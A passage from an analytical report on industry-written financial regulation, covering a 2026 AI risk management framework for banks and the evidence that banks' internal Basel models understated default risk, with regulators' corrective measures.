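Other objectives concern the model more directly. The framework has 59 under the heading "Measure", though the two that Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarises are about examining and documenting privacy risks and setting up procedures for customers' consent. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reads the objectives as requiring tests for bias, independent validation, and checks for drift, meaning a change in a model's performance over time. It also says firms must define how explainable a model's decisions have to be, in proportion to the risk.

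A bank that follows the framework thoroughly will therefore measure how its models behave, but the bank chooses the measures and thresholds, and no model has to reach a set result. The objective on shutdown may be the closest to a pass-or-fail test. It requires a firm to be able to disengage a system that performs inconsistently, and an examiner could check this by asking the bank to switch the model off.

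KPMG notes that the framework is "not considered a risk assessment", that its examples of evidence won't necessarily satisfy a regulator, and that firms should weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it.

### How cybersecurity went

The same institute had already produced a cybersecurity standard called the Profile, whose history gives some idea of what may happen to the AI framework.

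In June 2015 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the US bank regulators coordinate, released a voluntary Cybersecurity Assessment Tool. In August 2024 the council announced that it would retire the tool a year later. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in a bulletin that the tool's basic controls were sound but that the council had decided not to update it for newer government guidance (OCC, 2024). Banks could use that guidance directly, including goals for the financial sector that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, expected to publish later in 2024. Retirement wasn't the only option, since the credit union regulator kept its own version of the tool.

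The industry already had a replacement, the Profile, which is a list of statements against which a firm checks its own security. It grew out of an earlier list by the private council and was meant partly to save time. *The CRI Coalition*, published by DTCC, a founding member of the institute, cites an industry survey in which security chiefs reported spending up to 40% of their time on regulators' compliance requests. In 2020, ABA Banking Journal described the Profile as "accepted by the regulatory community". The journal is published by the American Bankers Association, which had an officer on the institute's board. The regulators hosted a webinar on the Profile on 13 August 2025, less than three weeks before the old tool's retirement, according to the FFIEC's *Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) Transition* (2025).

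The sector's goals came out on 24 August 2026, almost a year after the tool they were supposed to help replace was discontinued. The private council led the writing and took the goals from the Profile. The goals are mainly for banks' suppliers and smaller firms. The U.S. Treasury says one of their purposes is to "leverage industry leadership to avoid heavier regulatory alternatives". Pages of this government document carry the notice "Portions Courtesy Cyber Risk Institute, All Rights Reserved".

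Treasury says the goals create no new "supervisory expectations", but its own table labels 208 statements from the Profile the "Financial Institution Baseline Expectation". The defence is that these statements only restate what the law on protecting customers' data already requires of every bank. That's a fair point, but somebody still has to decide that a particular policy and set of minutes satisfy a general legal duty, and here the regulated firms made most of those decisions.

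### When "voluntary" wears off

The Global Treasurer's *The US Treasury's New AI Playbook* (2026) predicts that the list of 230 objectives will become the "de facto benchmark" once examiners have it. Lowenstein Sandler likewise expects it to become "examination scaffolding", with examiners asking who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works.

If that happens, a bank can still manage its AI differently, but it will have to explain why. Most banks will find it cheaper to fill in the list. They'll also demand the same answers from their suppliers, who had no choice in the matter. A binding rule would normally have required a published proposal and a period for public comment, but a voluntary document can acquire much of the same force without either. The authority may also lose some control, because if examiners come to rely on the institute's text and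 later find a gap, they must persuade the institute to revise it or write something of their own.

In April 2026 the federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' models, which had been a reference for the framework's writers. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too "novel and rapidly evolving", and that ignoring the guidance will not in itself bring criticism from supervisors. The agencies promised to ask the public for information on these kinds of AI, but in July that request was still only planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). For several months, then, the most detailed American text on how a bank should manage generative AI was one that banks had helped write. As Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license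 for inaction*, banks still had to face the risks in the meantime.

Regulators have since begun writing their own questions, which makes the law firm's prediction less certain. An OCC (2026) document gives examiners a framework for judging banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on testing, monitoring and independent challenge. In September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The states supervise about 79% of US banks. Examiners who use regulators' questions can treat the industry's framework as one way for banks to prepare their answers.

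It is less clear how hard examiners will press banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, argued in July for lighter supervision of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). A checklist that examiners can't enforce would place less of a burden on banks but would also protect others less.

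### Is it a good bargain?

The best argument for the framework is speed, because banks were already using generative AI and the industry finished a detailed document before regulators had asked their first formal question about the technology. Small banks benefit most, since they can download the material for free and start with 21 objectives instead of paying someone to work out what NIST's general principles mean for a lender. Treasury also released a lexicon of AI terms with the framework, so that banks, their suppliers and their examiners can at least use the same definitions.

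Consumers had much less influence on the result. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* discusses 103 comment letters sent to the department in 2024, some of them from consumer groups. In one letter, 25 organisations including Americans for Financial Reform (2024) asked for an approach based on people's rights and "not solely" on risk. The framework that followed treats AI as a risk to manage across the firm. Published descriptions of who wrote it mention financial firms, trade associations, advisers, tool providers and government agencies, but no consumer group.

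A consumer group would probably have put different things on the list. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* (2026) proposes judging financial AI partly by how easily customers can opt out of it and how well a company compensates or otherwise helps the people it harms. In its survey of 4,073 American adults, only 8% thought current laws protected them adequately. Consumer Reports calls existing evaluation frameworks in general "limited and incomplete", without singling out this one. In May 2026, 90 groups signed Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joined by 89 Groups to Oppose Financial AI Sandbox Giveaway* (2026), a letter against a bill that would let firms deploy AI without complying with federal financial oversight. That fits Wagner's finding that public-interest groups take part in the well-known disputes, while a 400-page guide to evidence gets little attention.

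There is also little evidence of whether the framework works. Most of the visible activity since February comes from companies with something to sell, such as KPMG and the software firm RegScale, which says its product will "soon" support the framework. Neither company says how many banks have completed the questionnaire or gives an example of a bank that withdrew a model because of the results. The framework does not require an outside check that would reveal such cases.

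Some financial firms seem to want outside checks on AI, at least for their suppliers. At a Treasury roundtable in April 2026, several complained that vendors may add AI to their products without telling them. According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), participants asked regulators to help develop industry standards, certification and validation practices for AI supply chains. A bank can write policies for a model it bought, but it may need someone else to examine and test the model.

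## What happened when banks supplied the models that set their own capital requirements?

Veritas and the American framework give outsiders little to check afterwards, because neither requires a bank to predict anything, but banks' internal models produce many predictions. If a bank gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, about 100 should default, and if 300 do, the estimate was probably too low. Central banks keep records of who defaulted, so researchers can compare the models' predictions with actual defaults. The banks' models have performed poorly in these checks, though it is less clear how much of the error was deliberate.

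### How banks came to supply the numbers

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Shareholders tend to earn a higher return when the bank needs less capital, so banks usually want a low requirement. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, sets the international standards.

The Basel Committee's first agreement, in 1988, gave ordinary company loans a fixed risk weight of 100% and required banks to hold capital worth 8% of the weighted amount. A bank therefore needed 8 million of capital for a loan of 100 million, whether the borrower was financially sound or close to collapse. Since riskier borrowers paid more interest, banks had an incentive to choose riskier loans.

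The second agreement, Basel II, appeared in June 2004 as the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*. If its supervisor approved, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD) with its own model and put the result into a formula that the Committee had written. Under the "foundation" version, the bank estimated only the PD. Under the "advanced" version, it also estimated how much it would lose on each default. The Committee wrote that it planned to keep the overall amount of required capital roughly the same while giving banks an incentive to move to the advanced methods.

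*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the conditions German banks had to meet to use their own models. A bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors examined the models one portfolio at a time and withheld approval from those that performed poorly or lacked data. After approval, the bank had to check each model every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults. It couldn't move individual loans in or out of an approved portfolio to suit itself. On paper, this is a careful division of work in which the authorities write the formula, the banks write and run the models, and the supervisors judge them.

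### What a small change in an estimate is worth

For loans to companies, the formula is:

```
K = LGD × [N(z) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

z = [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] / √(1 − R)
R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)
b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

Risk weight = 12.5 × K
```

- K is the capital needed for each unit of the loan. Multiplying it by 12.5 turns it into a risk weight, because 12.5 times 8% is 100%.
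- PD is the probability of default within one year, as the bank estimates it.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.
- R measures how far borrowers get into trouble at the same time.
- N turns a score on the standard bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse.
- 0.999 is the level of safety. The capital should cover the losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.
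- M is the maturity of the loan in years, and b adjusts for the extra time that a long loan has to go bad.

A loan of 100 million with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years has an R of 0.193 and a z of −1.08, which gives an N(z) of 14.0%. This means that about 14 in every 100 such borrowers would default in a bad year of the kind expected once in a thousand years. The formula subtracts the 1% that the bank should expect and cover from its income, which leaves 13.0%. Multiplying by the 45% loss gives 5.9%, and the maturity term raises that to 7.4%. The loan has a risk weight of 92% and needs 7.4 million of capital.

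If the bank estimates the PD at 0.5% instead, the same steps give a risk weight of 70% and a capital requirement of 5.6 million, a quarter less for the same loan to the same borrower.

| PD | Risk weight | Capital on a loan of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 115% | 9.2 million |
| 1% | 92% | 7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | 5.6 million |
| 0.1% | 30% | 2.4 million |
| 0.05% | 20% | 1.6 million |

The Committee published risk weights of this kind, also for a maturity of 2.5 years, in an annex, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*. It gave a discount on loans to firms with sales below €50 million.

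The curve is steepest for the safest borrowers. Lowering a PD from 2% to 1% saves 1.8 million, while lowering one from 0.1% to 0.05%, a change one-twentieth the size, saves 0.8 million. The smaller change would also be very hard to detect. Among 1,000 borrowers, a true PD of 0.1% implies one default a year on average, while a claimed PD of 0.05% implies one every two years. Several years of records from one bank might not be enough to tell these apart.

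### Predictions against defaults

German banks moved to the new approach gradually, so for several years the same bank held two kinds of loan. For "model loans", the bank's estimate of the probability of default (PD) helped to set the capital requirement. The bank also estimated a PD for "fixed-weight loans", which had not yet been approved for the new approach, but it did not affect the requirement. Behn and colleagues compared the two kinds using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use models, and these made about half of the loans.

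| Year | Model loans: average PD | Model loans: defaulted | Fixed-weight loans: average PD | Fixed-weight loans: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The banks' estimates were too optimistic in all five years for loans where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. For loans where the estimate didn't affect capital requirements, they were about right in 2008 and too cautious afterwards. The loans whose capital requirements were set by the banks' models were supposedly less risky than the others, but a larger share of them defaulted.

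The error was proportionally largest for the safest loans, where the formula's capital requirement rises fastest with the estimated probability of default (PD). In the safest quarter of loans covered by the models, the average PD was 0.06%, but the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. In the riskiest quarter, the default rate was only 1.2 times the estimate.

Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the requirement on the unsecured part of these loans from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. About €24 billion of the €34.7 billion gap came from the safest quarter of the loans. The calculation is rough because a PD should reflect the long-run default rate, and these five years began with a financial crisis, so defaults may have been unusually high. But the gap never closed, even though the German economy was recovering for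 much of the period.

### The same borrower in different banks' models

Because the two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from at least two of the banks in the same year, with a model loan from one and a fixed-weight loan from another. A PD describes the company rather than the loan, so both banks were estimating the same thing. The PDs on the model loans were still 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, correcting this would raise the capital requirement from 5.19% of the loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

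In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, which allows a similar comparison on a larger scale. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. In the 2014 version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, they used quarterly reports from 15 banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013 to compare each bank's estimated probability of default (PD) with the median for all banks reporting on the same loan that quarter. On average, one bank's PDs were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

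A spread like that shows only that the banks disagreed, since the median estimate can also be wrong. Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with later defaults. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, so their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements. These banks already had a reason, though, to choose methods that would suit them later.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large international banks rated the same governments, banks and companies, and also examined supervisors' data on more than 100 banks. Up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. The rest came from differences in the practices of banks and supervisors. At the extremes, these differences in practice could raise or lower a 10% capital ratio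 by 2 percentage points.

The banks in that exercise broadly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The German evidence is similar, in that approved models were slightly better than unapproved ones at separating borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. So the banks did have the expertise the Committee hoped to use. But the capital requirement depends on the level of the PD as well as the ranking, and a model can rank every borrower correctly while underestimating all of their PDs.

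### Banks short of capital reported less risk

If banks underestimate risk to save capital, those with the least capital to spare should do so most. Plosser and Santos tested this with the Tier 1 ratio, which is a bank's core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. For each percentage point by which a bank's ratio was lower, its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were 0.07 percentage points lower than other banks' estimates for the same loans. Across whole portfolios, the gap in PDs between weakly and strongly capitalised banks could reach one percentage point, enough to change risk-weighted assets by about a third. Low PDs reduce risk-weighted assets and so raise the ratio, which on its own would link low PDs to high ratios, the opposite of what the study found.

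Behn and colleagues found the same in Germany. Even when they compared loans to the same company in the same year, all assessed with the banks' own models, the bank with less capital reported the lower probability of default.

Trading provides a separate test of banks' models because its results arrive daily. A bank reports its value at risk, the loss that its trading positions should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. The capital charge is the value at risk times a multiplier, which rises from 3 to 4 as exceptions accumulate over a year.

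A bank whose honest figure is 10 million faces a charge of 30 million if it reports that figure, and 24 million if it reports 8 million instead. If losses follow the bell curve, the lower figure should produce about eight exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, instead of two or three. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75 and the charge back to 30 million. This increase comes only after the exceptions have happened, and a bank short of capital may care more about this quarter.

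Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded the risk levels it had reported substantially more often in the next quarter. This was especially common when the whole financial system was under stress, and at banks with large trading operations. In their first draft, from 2014, they reported three times as many of these violations after equity fell by one standard deviation, but that figure is not in the published abstract.

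A market crash reduces banks' equity and also causes models built on calm years to fail, so equity losses and model failures would occur together even at an honest bank. Begley and colleagues address this problem by using a feature of the Basel rules that makes the expected benefit of underreporting jump at a certain point. There is no reason to expect market turmoil to jump at the same point, so a change in banks' behaviour there is better evidence that the incentive matters.

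The cross-country evidence is broader but less precise. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) studied 115 banks in 21 OECD countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets once a bank's supervisor had approved its models. The fall alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because Basel II was meant to reward banks for adopting models. But it was largest among weakly capitalised banks, and it remained after they accounted for the kinds of assets each bank held. They concluded that better risk measurement could not explain all of it.

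Behn and colleagues found the largest errors on the safest loans. They explained this by the steep part of the curve relating PD to required capital, where a small change in PD saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that the link with capital was strongest on the riskiest loans, and explained this by the flat part, where a bank needs a larger change to save the same amount. Both results can be true, because the German team measured mostly in proportions and the American team in percentage points. But the same curve can explain either result, so neither adds much to the evidence of a motive. The findings about weakly capitalised banks don't have this problem.

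### Honest explanations

A bank's estimates could be low without anyone trying to save capital, for example if it built its models on data from good economic years. One would then expect the estimates to be too low in the downturn and too high in the recovery. The estimates for the German fixed-weight loans roughly fit that pattern, but those for the model loans don't. The main strength of both loan-level studies is that they compare different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, and the economy can't explain those differences.

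A bank that knows its customers well may correctly judge a company to be safer than other banks think, and so deserve the lower requirement. If such skill explained the low estimates, the borrowers given them would default less often. The German default records count strongly against this as a general explanation. Plosser and Santos had no defaults to compare, so they cannot rule it out in the same way. They did find, from only eight banks, that weakly capitalised banks' PDs explained less of the variation in the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had.

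Poor data or weak modelling would produce errors in both directions. It's hard to see why either would make estimates too low mainly when a bank needs capital, or only on loans where the estimate affects the capital requirement. Behn and colleagues' strictest comparison also allowed for any difference between banks in a given year, including the quality of their staff and data, and the estimated probabilities of default were still 22% lower on loans covered by the models.

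Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time, because a bolder bank might both hold little capital and take a rosy view of borrowers. When a bank's capital ratio fell, its risk estimates fell relative to those of its peers, which a fixed attitude to risk can't explain. The link between capital and risk estimates was also weaker for listed companies, where public information leaves less room for judgement.

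The *winner's curse* is the hardest explanation to dismiss. If five banks each make an honest but imperfect estimate of a company's risk, the most optimistic one is likely to offer the best terms and win the business. Its loan book then fills with companies whose risk it has underestimated, even though no bank deliberately lowered an estimate. This fits one of the German results very well. When a portfolio moved to the model approach, the estimated default probabilities on existing loans did not fall, and most of the bias came from new loans. The gap between estimate and outcome was worse for model loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Fixed-weight loans showed no such difference.

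The interest rates, however, suggest to Behn and colleagues that the banks knew about the risk they were not reporting. A bank that wrongly believes a company is safe should charge it less, but the banks charged the same company 1 to 2 percentage points more on model loans. Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and their comparison within companies uses only 1,677 observations. They accept that the winner's curse may have played some part. Plosser and Santos made a related check on lead banks, which arrange shared loans and are less able to take part only when they feel optimistic. The link between low capital and low PDs was stronger among lead banks than in the whole sample.

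Incentives probably account for much of the bias, and selection for some of the rest. None of this amounts to fraud, as Behn and colleagues say explicitly. A bank's models could legitimately include opinions about the quality of a company's management, and a loan officer could override a result that seemed unreasonable, as long as this didn't happen too often. An officer who leaves a vague worry about a borrower out of the file has broken no clear rule, but if many officers do it, the bank's capital will be too low.

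### How it got past the supervisors

German supervisors had hundreds of models to check and assessed them one at a time, which left few defaults to judge each model by. They also did not see the loans' interest rates. Behn and colleagues could pool all the banks' loans over five years. But the German central bank already owned the register they used, and the American data came from a programme that federal regulators run, so the authorities had much of the evidence before anyone combined it.

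Behn and colleagues think their results fit supervisors who were captured by the banks and supervisors who were naive equally well. They reject the idea that supervisors knowingly tolerated the underreporting to encourage lending, because senior officials later described the flaws as a problem to fix.

Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models would have solved the problem, since banks would have adapted to an official model too, for instance by lending to companies whose risk it underestimated. That seems likely, but their own evidence suggests that the amount of discretion also matters. Loans under the advanced version, where banks estimated more of the inputs, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the foundation version, though the samples were too small for a firm statistical test. The Committee eventually limited how far a bank's models could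 reduce its capital requirement.

Smaller banks lost out in either case. Only the largest banks applied, because of the fixed cost of building models and getting them approved, and after the reform those banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. As Peltzman argued about drug companies, the cost of the test kept small rivals out, but here the test was also lenient for the banks that got in.

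### Did the large banks shape the rule itself?

The loan records alone don't show capture, because banks can exploit a rule they had no part in writing. The political scientist Ranjit Lall thinks capture happened earlier, in the drafting. In *From failure to failure* (2012), he argues that large international banks shaped Basel II, and that its successor, Basel III, fell short for similar reasons. In a book chapter on the same subject, he writes that the large banks "systemically manipulated" Basel II's provisions at the expense of smaller competitors and of financial stability. He puts much weight on timing, because the large banks had access to the Committee while the agenda was still open, and others arrived after it had made the main choices. In *Distributional Consequences* (2014), he treats the negotiations largely as a fight between the large international banks and the rest of the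 industry.

Kevin Young, another political scientist, studied lobbying of the Committee and came to a more sceptical view in 2012. He concluded that the banks had a great deal of access but often failed to get what they asked for. If so, the number of meetings is a poor guide to influence, and the same caution applies to counts of contacts like Wagner's at the EPA.

Lall and Young disagree partly about what counts as influence. Lall looks at who gained from the outcome, an approach open to Noll's objection that every rule has winners. Young looks at whether lobbying succeeded, but a lobbyist can lose most requests and still win the most important one. For the large banks, that was arguably permission to use their own estimates.

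The German figures help to separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the banks' inputs. Behn and colleagues calculated what the formula would have required for the fixed-weight loans, using the PDs that the banks reported for them. The average risk weight would have been 59.0%, compared with 61.6% under the old approach. That small discount is about what one would expect from a Committee trying to encourage the switch. On the actual model loans, the average was 49.0%. Part of that difference may reflect different borrowers and collateral, but much of it came from PDs that were too low. The formula itself therefore lowered requirements only slightly. The weak point was letting banks supply the inputs without a penalty strong enough to deter them from understating risk.

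The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The Committee aimed to match capital to risk without lowering the total much, which is a fair statement of the public interest, and in Germany the requirements fell well short of that aim. Lall gives reasons to think that the large banks wanted a rule of this kind and worked for it. It is harder to show that their pressure caused the decision, because officials had a good reason of their own to want the banks' models. The old risk weights treated a thriving company and a failing one alike, and the banks were better at telling them apart.

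## How did regulators correct the banks' models, and how well did that work?

Regulators have tried to stop banks from understating risk by penalising failed forecasts, comparing banks with one another, inspecting their models and limiting how much banks can reduce their capital requirements by using models. Stress tests can also show whether results differ when the authority runs the model instead of the banks.

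### Counting the bad days

The oldest correction is the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), which covers trading. Under it, a bank's capital charge rises with its exceptions, the days on which it lost more than it forecast. The Basel Committee now sets these bands:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase in the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
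| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% |

The largest penalty is still a third of the charge, as it was under the older multipliers.

The amber zone exists because luck has a large effect on one year's count. A bank with a perfectly accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions. If losses follow the bell curve, a bank that reports a figure 12% too low should expect five exceptions a year, but has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The Committee rejected a single threshold for this reason, according to SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, part of the Saudi central bank's rulebook. A red result is strong evidence that a model is inaccurate, since an accurate one would land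 in the red zone about one year in 4,000.

This is an outcome check with an automatic penalty, which neither Veritas nor the American AI framework has. But it treats all exceptions equally, so a loss just over the forecast counts the same as one five times as large. The penalty also didn't prevent the underreporting that Begley and colleagues found. When markets fell in 2020 and exceptions multiplied, the EU changed its law so that supervisors could disregard exceptions that weren't caused by faults in a model. That may have been fair to banks with good models, but it waived the penalty in the kind of market that the capital is for.

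### A margin model that the industry wrote

The derivatives industry's own model has a similar check. When two large firms trade derivatives without a clearing house, rules in the main financial centres require each to give the other collateral, called initial margin. If one firm defaults, the margin should cover the other's losses from ten days of market moves in 99 cases out of 100. Two firms with different models would argue about the amount, so ISDA, the industry's trade association, wrote the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM), which firms began using in 2016.

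The model multiplies a position's sensitivity to each market price by a risk weight, then combines the results, allowing for prices that tend to move together. If a swap loses €10,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point that interest rates rise, and the risk weight is 60, the margin is €600,000. A rise of 0.8 percentage points in ten days would then cause a loss of €800,000, which is €200,000 more than the margin.

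ISDA recalibrates the weights using recent prices and a past period of market stress. It did this once a year until 2025, and has done it twice a year since. Firms backtest the margin against the losses their positions would have made and report serious shortfalls. Supervisors review the model. An EU law that took effect in December 2024 made validating the model centrally the responsibility of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank regulation across the EU.

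ISDA's margin model has understated risk when markets changed quickly. After interest rates moved sharply in 2022, ISDA recalibrated the model outside its yearly schedule because weights based partly on calmer years had become too low. When this happens, firms hold too little margin until new weights take effect.

Still, the industry wrote this method and regularly finds and corrects its errors. Firms have some reason to do this because they receive margin as well as pay it, so a low weight leaves them exposed to their trading partners. Backtesting also relies largely on market prices, which are harder for one firm to skew than an opinion about a borrower. The incentives are imperfect, since all the dealers save money when margins are low. Because they share one model, they would also all be short of margin on the same day if it set margins too low.

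### Comparing banks with one another

A trading desk produces 250 results a year, but a loan portfolio produces only one default rate a year, so supervisors need other ways to check loan models. A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on amending ITS on benchmarking of internal models* (2026) explains that EU law requires supervisors to assess the quality of banks' models every year, and that the EBA calculates benchmark values to help them. Banks use their trading models to value the same set of invented positions, and the EBA compares their loan estimates for similar classes of borrower. If a bank's results differ greatly from its peers', its supervisor must find out why, and act if the bank's method understates the capital it needs.

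Banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) have moved closer together, according to EBA (2026). For company loans, the gap between banks near the top and bottom of the range narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The middle half of the banks hardly changed, so most of the narrowing came from outliers. Estimates of the loss given default (LGD) show no clear trend.

The EBA also compared PDs with default rates averaged over ten years, and the average PD was higher in every class of loan. That is encouraging, and the opposite of what Behn and colleagues found in Germany. However, the ten years don't include the financial crisis, while the German data began in the middle of it. Default rates on most kinds of retail loan have also risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the PDs.

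Supervisors judged almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several portfolios they found 10% to 13% of estimates unjustifiably low, whereas the share that was unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. Supervisors may look harder for low estimates, but honest mistakes should be split more evenly between too low and too high.

It's less clear that the comparison leads to action. When the EBA asked supervisors how they had used the benchmarks, in 49% of responses they reported not using them to identify new underestimation. The EBA explains that in many cases supervisors were already dealing with the problem through existing measures. These include a programme of model repairs that banks were supposed to have mostly finished by January 2022, though some portfolios were not due to comply until 2026.

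Benchmarking can't reveal an error that all the banks share. If every bank estimates a 0.5% probability of default for a group of borrowers and 1% of them default, every bank still matches the benchmark.

The EBA has begun to avoid part of this problem by also comparing the PDs banks use for capital with those they estimate for their published accounts. Banks use the accounting PDs to set aside money for expected losses. These are usually lower than the capital PDs, which include margins for caution, but in about a quarter of cases they are higher. The EBA suggests that this is because accounting estimates respond more to the current economy. Even so, a supervisor should want to know why a bank reported a higher PD to its shareholders than it used for capital.

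### Inspecting the models

From 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them severe. In models for lending to households and small firms, inspectors found at least one severe problem with the probability of default (PD) in 67% of investigations, and with the loss given default (LGD) in 95% of the investigations that covered it.

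The ECB followed up with 253 binding decisions, some still in preparation when it published the results. About three-quarters limited how a bank could use a model or required the bank to change the model's results. The ECB estimated that these limits, together with the model changes it approved, would add 12%, or about €275 billion, to the risk-weighted assets covered by the models. The basic 8% capital requirement on that increase is €22 billion. In a press release, the ECB (2021) said banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

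A correction of 12% is small compared with the German results, where using actual default rates would have raised the requirement on the unsecured part of the loans by about 76%. The German period included a crisis, which accounts for some of the difference. The two exercises also measured different things. Behn and colleagues compared predictions with defaults, while the ECB's inspectors mainly checked whether models complied with the rules. A model can comply and still predict badly, particularly if few borrowers in its portfolio ever default.

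The ECB was more likely to order a change where a rule was specific, such as how to calculate a default rate, but where banks were free to design their own approach, it often asked them to document, analyse or justify it. A bank that argues for flexibility while a method is being drafted may therefore still benefit years later, when an inspector has no clear breach to point to.

The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use internal models, and noted that some of the deficiencies came from unclear rules or from old differences between countries. The Basel Committee's final standards are stricter in places. They stop banks from using their own LGD models for some portfolios with few defaults, where the ECB's inspectors had also had to impose limits.

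### A floor under the result

The Basel Committee's output floor limits the benefit of a low estimate without anyone having to prove that the estimate is wrong. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the regulators' standard method. It must then use the larger of two numbers:

```
Risk-weighted assets = max(model result, 72.5% × standard result)
```

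If the models give 50 and the standard method gives 100, the bank must use the floor of 72.5. If the models give 80, the floor has no effect.

The three main Western jurisdictions are at very different stages. Their standard methods also differ somewhat, but the same example shows the contrast.

| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 | Result for a bank with 50 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The floor is 55% and reaches 72.5% in 2030 | 55 |
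| UK | The floor is due to start at 60% in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 | 50 |
| US | The largest banks calculate both ways and use the more binding result | 100 |

The current American rule is in effect a floor of 100% (Moore & Van Allen, *Capital Recalibration*). In March 2026 US regulators proposed going further and ending the use of internal models for credit and operational risk (Mondaq, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*). Banks could still use models for trading, with no output floor. Supervisors would have to approve those models one trading desk at a time (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

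The floor is crude, because a bank that needs 100 can still report 72.5. It also applies to the bank's total, so a cautious estimate for one portfolio can offset an understated estimate for another. Suppose the standard method gives 100 for each of two portfolios, and the bank's models give 40 for one and 110 for the other. The models' total of 150 is above the floor of 145, so the bank can keep its estimate of 40.

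When the floor does bind, a bank can no longer reduce its required capital by lowering its estimate of a loan's probability of default. But a riskier loan then requires no more capital than a safer one if the standard method gives both the same weight. The Committee originally allowed models because of this problem. A bank with unusually safe loans also has to hold more capital than their risk warrants.

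Until the end of 2032, the EU allows a bank to use a lower standard weight for a company without a credit rating if the bank estimates the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. The floor, which was meant to limit the effect of banks' own estimates, therefore depends partly on those estimates.

### Stress tests as a second experiment

A stress test estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession described by an authority. In the EU, banks calculate their losses with their own models, following a common method, and supervisors check the results against their own model. In the US, the Federal Reserve calculates the official results with its own models, which use the same parameters for every bank.

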